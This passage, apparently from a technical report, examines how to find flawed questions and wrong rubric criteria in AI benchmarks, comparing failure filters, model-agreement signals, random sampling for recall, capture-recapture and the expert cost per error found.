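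One specialist reviewed each question, outlining an approach before reading the reference solution. The specialists found flaws in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts and failed the other 14 every time. A filter that flags only questions with no accepted answer would therefore have flagged 14. Even if all 14 were flawed, the filter would have caught only 14 of the 30 flawed questions (47% recall) and missed the other 16.

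A looser rule could flag every question that the model fails at least once. In 200 attempts on CMT-Benchmark, four for each of its 50 questions, the grader rejected 78 answers. The 14 questions that the model never solved account for 56 of these. The other 22 came from 8 to 22 questions that it failed one to three times each, so the looser rule would flag 22 to 36 questions in total. It might catch every flaw, but experts could have to read nearly three-quarters of the test.

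A model can get a flawed question right by guessing what the writer left out. The same team reviewed 56 challenges from CritPt, another expert-written physics test, and found flaws in 21. One asks for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two energies differ by a factor of four. The team did not have the official answers, so the specialists derived their own. Given the original wording and graded against these answers, GPT-5.6-Sol failed all four attempts on only 7 of the 56 challenges, so the filter could have caught at most 7 of the 21 flawed ones.

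The CMT-Benchmark limit covers both flawed questions and wrong reference answers. A missing convention that most physicists would guess does less harm than a wrong reference answer, and a failure filter may well catch a higher share of the wrong answers than of the flawed questions. The CritPt figure covers only flawed questions, because the specialists had replaced all the reference answers.

### Using which models fail

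A failure rate doesn't show whether strong or weak models failed, which is a useful clue. Suppose 80 models answer two questions and 48 fail each one.

| | Correct among 40 stronger models | Correct among 40 weaker models | Failure rate | Correlation between strength and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 24 | 8 | 60% | +0.41 |
| Question 2 | 8 | 24 | 60% | −0.41 |

Question 1 looks hard but sound, while Question 2's reference answer seems to reward a mistake that stronger models have stopped making. A ranking by failure rate would treat the two questions the same.

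Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, built an audit on this idea. They start from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its average score, which makes sense if one underlying ability explains the results. Under that assumption, the chance that a model answers a question correctly follows the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

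P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Because more ability raises the chance of success on every question, success on one question should not correlate negatively with success on another, and it should correlate positively with the total score. The audit flags the questions that depart furthest from this pattern. Truong and colleagues tried three statistics, two based on correlations between questions and one on each question's correlation with the total score.

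Truong and colleagues first tested the three statistics on a 997-question version of GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of the questions as invalid. The researchers ranked the questions from most to least suspicious, then measured precision at k, the share of the first k questions that were invalid, and sensitivity, the share of all invalid questions that appeared in those first k. If an expert read 50 questions and all were invalid, precision would be 100% but sensitivity only 57% (50 of 88). All three statistics found invalid questions faster than simpler measures, such as how much the models disagreed. But each missed some that another caught, and new finds became rarer further down the list.

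The team then applied one of the statistics to nine tests and had experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, the experts confirmed problems in 42 of the 50 (84%). One confirmed example comes from AIR-Bench, a safety test in which some prompts use heavy slang. The prompt calls a woman a "bird", and models that wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

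The 84% includes grader errors as well as flawed questions. In one GSM8K problem, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. When people inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a problem of either kind, and 93% of those problems were in the grading. If that rate held throughout GSM8K, 50 questions chosen at random would include about 15 with a problem, so precision on GSM8K needs to be well above 30% to show that the statistics help.

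This approach also needs a lot of data. Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, and precision fell when they used fewer. The approach can't assess a question that every model fails, because a correlation needs variation in the results. An auditor could use failure counts for those questions and the correlations for the rest.

Truong and colleagues leave free-response tests to future work. A table of "met" and "not met" verdicts would fit their method, provided the auditor reverses the verdicts on criteria that deduct points. Otherwise, sound criteria of that kind would correlate negatively with the others, and the audit would flag them. The method's assumption of a single underlying ability is a harder problem, because a rubric may reward both completeness and brevity. Longer replies tend to be more complete but less brief, so the audit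 could flag a sound criterion that rewards brevity.

### When models share a wrong answer

Models don't always make their mistakes independently, so when several models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer, the reference answer is not necessarily very likely to be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' mistakes are not independent.

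Degtiarev and colleagues reused saved answers from three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images, each with a reference answer. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the answers that the software could read matched each other but not the reference answer. On 17 of these, it could read only two of the three answers. The team calls the 134 questions candidates because no person has checked them. The rate is similar to the error rate other researchers found by having people relabel MMStar, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the two methods would flag the same questions.

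When two of the models both disagreed with the reference answer, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26% to 27%. Some of this agreement is probably due to wrong reference answers, but models can also misread an image in the same way. The candidates were most common among questions about what an image shows, at 11.6% and 14.4% in the two perception categories, and least common in mathematics and reasoning. The three models were fairly small, so these results may not apply to the strongest ones.

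A bug in an early version of the software replaced some of the models' answers with the reference answer, which cut the number of candidates from 134 to 12. Auditors who reuse old results should check that the files contain the models' actual answers.

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) conclude that agreement among models is a reason to review a reference answer but not evidence of an error, because models may have the same gaps in their knowledge. They compared seven models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and all seven chose the same non-reference option on two questions. The team checked one of the two by hand and found independent evidence that the reference answer was wrong. They also checked two other suspicious questions, one of which was ambiguous, while the other listed the same wrong option twice.

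Agreement is even less informative when a verdict has only two values. Degtiarev and colleagues found that their methods did not work properly on a yes/no test, where models often agree by chance. Rubric verdicts also have only two values, so an auditor needs to read the replies behind them. If a criterion requires 500 mg and ten replies recommend 250 mg, the auditor has good reason to check the criterion, but much less reason if the ten replies don't mention a dose.

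### What two coding tests showed

OpenAI has audited two programming benchmarks. In both, a model tries to fix a bug or add a feature in existing software, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded. Developers originally wrote most of these tests for one particular change to the code, so the tests act like reference answers and can reject a correct solution.

In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

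| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests fail unless the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. This is the programming equivalent of an over-specific criterion. All 82 flawed problems had already passed the three-person review, so at least 16% of the 500 problems in the finished benchmark were flawed. The second audit did not cover the other 362 problems, which o3 could solve reliably.

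OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that test too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 (70%) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 (87%) to be broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

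A filter based on failures alone would have missed some of these tasks, because their tests are so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents found it in only 4.1%. OpenAI's filter could catch such tasks because it also examined the tests. A rubric criterion is too lenient in the same way if it gives full points to a reply that merely mentions a subject.

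Epoch AI used AI to help review the problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but said people would check them thoroughly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection and more than the review had flagged in May. Model failures may have played little part in choosing which problems to review, so this is better evidence that expert-written tests contain many errors than that model failures help auditors find them.

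### How training removes the signal

SWE-bench Verified also shows why a failure filter can stop working. OpenAI found that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The test for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the developers had added this parameter around a particular release of the software. The model passed the test because it had learned about the change during training. An auditor who looked only at tasks that GPT-5.2 failed would have missed all 31.

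Training on a rubric can have the same effect more directly, because it rewards the policy for meeting wrong criteria. In the example with 1,000 criteria, suppose training reduces g from 0.8 to 0.2 while f is 0.01. The policy now fails 10 of the 50 wrong criteria and about 10 of the 950 sound ones. Precision is still 51%, so the experts who read the flags would think the audit was working well. But recall has fallen to 20%, because the policy now meets 40 wrong criteria instead of 10. The 30 or so it has learned to meet are the ones that have changed its behaviour.

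Auditors should therefore collect failures before training begins, or use a strong model that has never trained on these rubrics. If training has already happened, they can use saved replies from the start of the run to find criteria the policy failed then but meets now. These include the wrong criteria it has learned to satisfy, but also the correct ones, so the list may be long.

### From questions to rubrics

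All these audits ranked or filtered whole questions or tasks, not the individual criteria of a rubric. The difference matters because even excellent replies fail many sound criteria. On HealthBench Professional, replies by specialists with unlimited time scored only 0.437 on average, so a model could plausibly fail 40% of sound criteria. The share of wrong criteria may also be small. If all 28 guideline contradictions that Kaul and Khurshid found were real errors, e would be 2.8% of the clinical criteria. With g = 0.8 and f = 0.4, wrong criteria would then account for only about 5% of failures.

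One way to improve on this is to separate replies that omit what the criterion asks for from replies that contradict it. An omission usually means the model was brief or overlooked something, while a contradiction means a strong model and a physician gave different advice, and one of them may be wrong. A grader could record this by choosing between "met", "omitted" and "contradicted".

Suppose the policy contradicts 2% of sound criteria and half of the wrong ones. With e still at 2.8%, flagging only contradictions would raise precision from about 5% to 42% but lower recall from 80% to 50%. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. A pilot on a few hundred criteria would give a rough estimate, as long as experts also reviewed criteria that the policy met.

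## How many wrong criteria does an audit miss?

Expert review of an audit's flags measures its precision but not its recall, which is the share of wrong criteria it caught. If experts confirm 90 of 100 flags, the audit may have caught 90 of 100 wrong criteria or 90 of 1,000. To estimate recall, experts also have to read some of the criteria that the audit passed.

Economists have the same problem when software labels their data. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes how Battaglia and colleagues checked a classifier that identifies remote jobs. They drew 1,000 job postings at random and read the 26 that the classifier had flagged, nine of which were not remote. Nobody read the other 974, and if 17 of those were remote, the classifier would have missed as many remote jobs as it found.

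### Reading a sample of the unflagged criteria

Suppose an audit flags 600 of 10,000 criteria and experts confirm that 240 are wrong, a precision of 40%. The experts then read 300 of the 9,400 unflagged criteria, chosen at random, and find 6 errors. That is 2% of the sample, and 2% of 9,400 is 188, so:

recall = 240 ÷ (240 + 188) = 56%

Experts have to choose which unflagged criteria to check at random. If they picked the ones that looked suspicious, they would probably find more than 2% wrong, and applying that rate to all 9,400 would overstate the number missed.

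Six errors are not many, and another random 300 might easily contain three or ten. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it works well for proportions near zero. For an observed proportion p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 300, this gives 0.9% to 4.3%.

| Error rate among unflagged criteria | Wrong criteria missed | Recall |
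|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (lower limit) | about 86 | 74% |
| 2.0% (estimate) | 188 | 56% |
| 4.3% (upper limit) | about 404 | 37% |

So the audit may have found anywhere from little more than a third to three-quarters of the errors. Reading four times as many unflagged criteria (1,200) and finding 24 errors would cut that range by about half, to between 46% and 65%.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested sampling methods on 30,908 image labels, 8.09% of which differed from a corrected version. The auditor checks labels until the margin of error falls to two percentage points, which took a median of 1,394 checks with one method and 1,539 with another. A sample of fixed size would need only about 750 checks, but the auditor would have to choose that size in advance, rather than look at the results along the way and stop once they are precise enough. A two-point margin would be far too wide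 for the example above, because two percent of 9,400 is 188, as large as the estimate itself.

Auditors tend to spend most of their reading on flagged criteria. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) used a dictionary of search terms to pick out newspaper articles. Its researchers read 480 flagged articles and measured precision to within three or four points. They also read 120 near misses, too few for a usable estimate of recall. They warn that anyone who improves the search terms after reading these articles needs fresh articles to test the new version. Likewise, an auditor who changes the flagging rule after seeing which errors it missed needs a new sample.

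Near misses are still worth reading, as long as the auditor scales the results for near misses and for other unflagged items separately, each to the size of its group. In the word-sense audit by Philippov and colleagues, experts could read all 59 items that fell one objection short of the threshold and a random sample of the remaining unflagged items. They could then count the wrong items among the 59, use the sample to estimate the number among the rest, and add the two figures.

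### When the sample contains no errors

An audit may have missed wrong criteria even if a random sample of the unflagged ones contains no errors. If a share p of the unflagged criteria is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So if the sample contains no errors, the error rate among unflagged criteria is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

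If all 300 sampled criteria had been sound, up to 1% of the unflagged criteria could still be wrong. At 1%, the audit would have missed 94 errors, and its recall would be 72%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the auditor would need to sample roughly 1,000 criteria and find none wrong.

Most of this reading is unavoidable. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) studies how many discarded items someone must check to guarantee that few are relevant, in systems that discard most items before a closer search. It proves that when no relevant items were discarded, simple random sampling needs only a constant factor more checks than the theoretical minimum.

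### What experts found in ImageNet's unflagged labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated error rates in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged an item when a trained model confidently predicted a different label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item. For the two largest sets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items. The team counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

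The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags, an error rate of about 6% for the whole set.

Northcutt and colleagues then checked what the flags had missed. Experts reviewed one unflagged ImageNet image from each of the 1,000 categories and one flagged image from each category that had any. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowd workers' five, and judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. A flagged label was 2.6 times as likely to be wrong, but there were eight times as many unflagged images, and 16% of those is about 7,100 errors. The team raised its estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%, so the flags had caught less than 30%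 of the errors.

That recall depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the missed cases, the image showed both the labelled object and another one that the model scored higher. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly wrong label and a clear replacement. If only such cases count, recall rises to between 40% and 50%, depending on whether one uses the experts' or the crowd workers' verdicts on the flagged images. These figures are approximate because the experts reviewed one image per category instead of a purely random sample. A rubric audit may also have to decide whether to count a criterion as wrong when it is defensible but too narrow.

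Errors that remain in a test can also favour the wrong models. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the flagged images that had a clear corrected label. The model that ranked first on the original labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the one that ranked last came first. The models that ranked highest on the original labels had learned the pattern of the errors. Correcting the confirmed errors hardly changed the ranking on the full test, but most of the test's errors remained uncorrected.

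Few later audits have sampled the items they did not flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* is an exception. It audited job postings labelled by a language model and sampled both flagged and unflagged ones. Correcting for the errors moved the main estimate by about 60%. Adding more model-labelled postings did not help, because it only made the uncorrected estimate more precise around the wrong value.

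Philippov and colleagues compared the 4,554 word-sense labels that their panel passed with the answers of five other model families. All five disputed 16 of the labels (0.35%), and four out of five disputed 51 (1.1%). They don't treat either figure as an error rate, since all the models may accept the same wrong label. They say that only lexicographers reviewing a random sample could provide an error rate, and they did not take such a sample.

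*BioEVAL* (2026) is a bioengineering test of 380 multiple-choice questions written by a consortium of institutions. After 21 models had answered them, experts rechecked the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. The second group could reveal wrong reference answers that all the models share, which checking only the questions that models fail would miss. But neither group was random, so their error rates can't be applied to the other 340 questions.

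### Estimating the total from two audits

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two audits. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release some, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose experts confirm 120 errors found by one audit method and 90 found by another, with 45 on both lists. The first method found 45 of the second method's 90 errors, or half. If it also found half of all the errors, its 120 are half of the total:

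total = 120 × 90 ÷ 45 = 240

Together, the two methods found 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different errors, so they missed an estimated 75. Their combined recall would be 165/240, or 69%. This calculation requires no extra work from an auditor who has already run both methods.

The estimate relies on the two methods being independent, so that errors found by one are no easier than average for the other to find. This is rarely true in audits of criteria. Almost any reader or model can easily notice a reversed sign, but a plausible dose that went out of date last year is hard for all of them to notice. Suppose the collection also contains 160 errors that neither method can detect. Both lists and the estimate of 240 stay the same, but the true total is 400, so combined recall is 41% instead of 69%.

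Language models probably share blind spots of this kind. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models from three families looked for faults in 110 pieces of code known to be defective, and 57 were not flagged by any model. In most of these cases, the specification left open what the code should do, so the models had no clear standard to judge it by. A model auditing a rubric has a similar difficulty when a criterion depends on an unstated assumption. According to the study, a defect these models missed may still be detectable.

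Philippov and colleagues found that frontier models agree with each other more than experts do. On the hard items, with similar senses grouped together, Cohen's kappa was 0.932 between models and 0.805 between lexicographers. For the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", three models from different companies all accepted the old label, which took "negotiation" to mean a discussion. The lexicographers unanimously rejected it. Two audits based on those models' answers would both have passed the wrong label.

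The two automated estimates for MedCalc-Bench agree closely, but both came from one model. For the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence about what both missed.

The estimate can also be too high. If one method looks only for false medical claims and the other only for vague wording, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. It is safer to estimate each kind of error separately, using two methods that can both detect it.

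A random sample makes a better second method because a criterion's chance of being selected doesn't depend on how easy its error is to find. This makes the two methods independent, unless the people reading the sample tend to miss the same kinds of errors as the audit.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The estimate of 188 missed errors assumes that the reviewers judged all 300 sampled criteria correctly, but they will have missed some errors and rejected some sound criteria. Rejecting sound criteria distorts the estimate most when errors are rare.

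Suppose 10 of 1,000 unflagged criteria are wrong, and reviewers reject 80% of wrong criteria and 3% of sound ones. They would reject 8 wrong criteria and about 30 sound ones. The observed error rate would be 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%, and almost four in five rejections would be false alarms. The same reviewers' rejections would be much more reliable for the 600 flagged criteria in the earlier example. If 240 of those are wrong, the reviewers would reject 192 wrong criteria and only about 11 sound ones.

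Epidemiologists correct disease surveys for imperfect tests with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which works here too:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that is (0.0377 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), which gives the correct 1%.

The next table applies the formula to the 6 errors in 300. It treats the 240 confirmed errors as settled, since flagged criteria usually get a fuller review.

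| Wrong criteria that reviewers catch | Sound criteria that they reject | Corrected error rate | Errors missed by the audit | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 188 | 56% |
| 80% | 0% | 2.5% | 235 | 51% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.3% | 119 | 67% |
| 80% | 2% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

An auditor can't tell whether the reviewers' recall is 51% or 100% without knowing whether they reject none of the sound criteria or 2% of them. If this false-alarm rate is higher than the observed rate, the formula gives a negative number of errors. The correction also adds uncertainty, because the auditor has to estimate both the reviewers' recall and their false-alarm rate.

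An audit can measure these rates by mixing two sets of criteria into the reviewers' work, one with known errors and one that a panel has confirmed as sound. The planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewers will appear better at catching errors than they are.

Trials of scientific peer review suggest that the catch rate can be low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a manuscript with eight deliberate weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. If reviewers of criteria caught only a quarter of the errors and raised no false alarms, the 6 errors they found would imply a true error rate of 8%. The audit would then have missed about 750 errors,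 and its recall would be 24%. Someone checking a single criterion has much less to read than a peer reviewer and should do better, but a catch rate close to 100% is not a safe assumption.

False alarms take less work to correct than misses. A sample of 300 criteria might produce ten objections, and a panel can check each against the literature and discard the mistaken ones. To reduce misses, another expert would have to read all 300 again.

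### Why audits of Humanity's Last Exam can't be pooled

Three outside teams have audited Humanity's Last Exam, but they measured different things, so their results are not estimates of the same error rate.

| Audit | Subject | Selection rule | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | All 321 text-only questions | Published research conflicts with the answer | 29% |
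| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | All 2,500 questions | A defect in the question, answer or worked solution | 46% revised, 28% undecided |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics | The 98 of 202 text-only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt | A flawed question or answer, including ambiguity and missing assumptions | 86 of the 98 (88%) |

Phan and colleagues, who organised the exam, report that experts disagreed on 15.4% of the public questions, lower than the 18% they found in biology, chemistry and health.

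Adding about 93 conflicting answers from FutureHouse to the 86 flawed physics questions and dividing by the 419 questions reviewed gives 43%, but this is not a meaningful error rate because the two groups selected questions differently. FutureHouse checked every text-only question in its subjects, while Ansari and colleagues checked only those that a strong model had failed, where flaws are much more common.

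Dividing the 86 flawed questions by all 202 physics questions also gives 43%, by coincidence, but this is only a minimum because nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model got right at least once. If all of those were flawed too, the rate would be 94%. The true rate is surely lower than that, but it may be well above 43%, since the same model solved at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions in CMT-Benchmark.

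The definitions of an error differ just as much. Suppose a physics question leaves out an assumption, and specialists can't agree on what its author intended. Ansari and colleagues would count this as an error. Zhai and colleagues might leave it undecided, as they did with most of the physics answers that failed their first review. FutureHouse's method would flag it only if a published paper contradicted the answer.

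Results also vary by subject. Among the questions that failed the first review by Zhai and colleagues, 67% of the chemistry answers were judged valid, compared with fewer than 30% of those in physics or engineering, mainly because the reviewers could not decide about the rest. A rate from chemistry and biology is therefore a poor guide to the exam's other subjects. Even within biology, the 38% of answers that Zhai and colleagues judged invalid can't be compared with FutureHouse's 29%, because the 38% excludes every question that passed the first review.

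Pooling would also count some questions twice, because two of the audits cover parts of an exam that the third covers in full. That overlap could be useful if the teams compared their verdicts question by question. If FutureHouse found that the literature contradicts an answer and Zhai and colleagues passed it unchanged, either FutureHouse was wrong to flag it or Zhai and colleagues missed an error, and a specialist could find out which.

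## What does each method cost per error found?

Specialists' time is usually the main expense in an audit, and the four methods use very different amounts of it. A simple model makes it possible to compare them:

cost per confirmed error = (criteria screened × screening cost + criteria reviewed × review cost) ÷ (criteria reviewed × precision)

The criteria screened are those that go through a cheap first stage, usually the whole collection, and the criteria reviewed are those that experts then read. The screening cost is the cost of the first stage per criterion. The review cost covers all the expert time spent on one reviewed criterion, including second reviewers and adjudicators. The number of errors that experts confirm is the number of criteria reviewed multiplied by precision. If experts read everything without a screen, the screening cost is zero and precision is the share of criteria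 that are wrong.

### Pay, time and model prices

Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers, including those who do simple labelling, at $31. Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offers US doctors $130 to $180. Other listings, quoted by gadallon in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, offer $60 to $80 for biology PhDs and $150 for finance experts. The closest match to audit work is Mercor's *Payer & Market Access Expert*, which offers $175 to $300 an hour to create and critique rubrics about drugs. Actual payments may differ from these advertised rates.

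A developer who hires through such a company also pays its margin. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, says Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its gross revenue. At that ratio, a physician who earns $150 an hour costs the developer $214 to $250.

Figures for time are harder to find. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians spent 919 hours writing rubrics for notes drafted by an AI system, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. The median rubric had five criteria, so each criterion took about 3.5 minutes. But the team used only 1,646 of the 3,060 rubrics that passed its checks, and dividing the hours among those alone gives nearly 7 minutes per criterion. Both figures include the time spent reading the case and comparing several draft notes. They are also for writing criteria, which may take more or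 less time than checking them.

In the same study, a language model wrote rubrics of four to six criteria for about $0.02 each, while a clinician's cost $29.50 each at an assumed $100 an hour. An audit that runs a model several times with web search would cost more than $0.02 per criterion. The cost also depends heavily on the model. Philippov and colleagues found a roughly 2,500-fold range in cost among the systems they tested on word senses.

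| Input | Reported | Assumed in the calculations below |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's pay per hour | $130 to $180 in one listing | $150 |
| Time for one expert to review one criterion | 3.5 to 7 minutes to write one | 3 minutes |
| Model check of one criterion | $0.02 to write a short rubric | $0.20 |

### Reading everything or only the flags

Reviewing each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria twice, at 3 minutes per review, would take about 4,856 hours and cost about $728,000. A recruiter's margin would raise that to between $1.0 and $1.2 million. Writing the criteria at 3.5 minutes each would have cost less, about $425,000, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls even the cost of expert writing prohibitive.

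Some projects save money by reviewing only part of the collection twice. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, at least one other expert reviews each rubric, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. This works out to about 1.3 reviews per criterion, which would cost about $473,000 for HealthBench.

If a model first flags 5% of the criteria, reviewing each of those 2,428 twice takes about 243 hours and costs about $36,000. Screening the whole collection with the model adds about $10,000. The cost per error found depends on how many of the flagged criteria are actually wrong. The next table assumes that 3% of all the criteria (1,457) are wrong, close to the 2.8% of clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional that Kaul and Khurshid found to conflict with guidelines. It also assumes that experts recognise every wrong criterion they read.

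| What experts read | Precision | Errors confirmed | Recall | Total cost | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48,562 criteria | 3% | 1,457 | 100% | $728,000 | $500 |
| A flagged 5%, no better than random | 3% | 73 | 5% | $46,000 | $630 |
| A flagged 5% | 10% | 243 | 17% | $46,000 | $190 |
| A flagged 5% | 30% | 728 | 50% | $46,000 | $63 |
| A flagged 5% | 50% | 1,214 | 83% | $46,000 | $38 |

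A useless filter costs more per error than reading everything, because the developer also pays for the screening. At 30% precision, the filter finds half the errors for about 6% of the cost of reading everything. To find the other 729 errors, experts would have to read the remaining 46,134 criteria for about $692,000, or $950 per error. A developer who quotes only the filter's $63 per error leaves out the half of the errors that the audit missed.

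Aiming for the lowest cost per error is also a mistake. Suppose a stricter filter flags only 1% of the criteria, with 60% precision. It would find 291 errors at $58 each, slightly less than the $63 above, but would miss 437 errors that the looser filter catches. Finding those extra errors costs only about $67 each, so the looser filter is probably the better choice.

The $36,000 estimate for reviewing the flags is probably too low, because reviewers have to read the conversation as well as the criterion. In a full review, they read each conversation once for all the criteria in its rubric, which average nearly ten in HealthBench. If reading the conversation takes 5 of the 29 minutes needed to review a whole rubric, each criterion takes about 2.5 minutes, so a single flagged criterion takes about 7.5 minutes including the reading. Reviewing the flags would then cost about $91,000 if each came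 from a different conversation. At 30% precision, the cost per error would rise from $63 to about $138, which is still far below $500.

### Reviews per confirmed error

Few audits report the hours experts spent, but several report enough to calculate the number of expert judgments per error found. In Ansari and colleagues' audit of failed physics questions, physics students made 446 first-round judgments and 56 third reviews. They found 143 flawed questions or reference answers, which works out to 3.5 judgments each. The lexicographers who worked with Philippov and colleagues reviewed 363 flagged items three times each and corrected 211 labels, or 5.2 judgments per correction. The physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues needed only 1.3 judgments per wrong label, but just one physician judged each case, and the team had chosen cases with unusually large disagreements.

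| What experts read | Judgments | Errors | Judgments per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics, failed questions | 206 | 86 | 2.4 |
| PHYBench, failed questions | 113 | 13 | 8.7 |
| PRISM-Physics, failed questions | 144 | 26 | 5.5 |
| UGPhysics, failed questions | 39 | 18 | 2.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark, all questions | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| CritPt, 56 of 70 challenges | 56 | 21 | 2.7 |
| Word senses, flagged labels | 1,089 | 211 | 5.2 |
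| MedCalc-Bench, strongest disagreements | 50 | 40 | 1.3 |

PHYBench required many judgments per error found because most of its failures were grader errors. If a better grader had removed all 95 grader errors from the four physics sets beforehand, the students would have needed about 2.2 judgments per error found instead of 3.5.

Reading every question in CMT-Benchmark took fewer judgments per error than any of the failure filters, because 60% of its questions were flawed and each had only one reviewer. A filter saves little when errors are that common. Judgments also vary in length, since checking a full physics solution takes longer than picking a word sense from a list.

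The word-sense audit could have reached the same labels with fewer judgments. Two matching votes decided each item, so the third lexicographer's vote was needed only when the first two disagreed. All three chose the same sense for 124 items. Two of the three agreed on another 183, and if the order of reviewers were random, the first two would have matched on about 61 of those. Skipping the third vote on the 124 items, these 61, and the items that two reviewers could not answer would have saved about 200 judgments and reduced the total to 4.2 per correction. But the team would have had less data on how often experts agree, which the study also aimed to measure.

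For second readers and grounding, the cost per error is a guess, because nobody determined which flags were correct in the largest studies. In the study by Akyürek and colleagues, the second expert screens 19,356 criteria, at $7.50 each. The roughly 1,180 objections would then each need two more reviews, at $15 for both, bringing the total to about $163,000. If half the objections were correct, each confirmed error would cost about $276.

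*OfficeTown* (2026) reports a similar review of criteria for office tasks in simulated companies. Its 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them. That is one recommendation for every 8.4 criteria, or about every 25 minutes of reading at the assumed pace. The count includes merges and splits, which improve a rubric's structure, so this figure doesn't show how long it takes to find a false claim.

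Grounding looks cheaper. Screening the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional at $0.20 each would cost $227. Having a physician then spend 15 minutes comparing each of the 28 contradictions with its guideline would add 7 hours, or $1,050. The cost per error would be about $91 if 14 contradictions were real errors, and about $426 if only three were. Building a grounded collection from the start takes more labour. Zhao and colleagues had three clinicians verify the evidence for 6,411 criteria, or 2,137 each if they divided the work evenly, although not every criterion made a medical claim.

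A developer who doesn't know how common errors are can run the audit in stages, which Ye and colleagues call "phased resource commitment". They first used the cheap objection design to see whether the error rate justified recomputing the labels, and only then asked physicians to work on the cases. They say that labeling the rest of the test would have taken physicians about ten times the clinical time available.

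### The four methods compared

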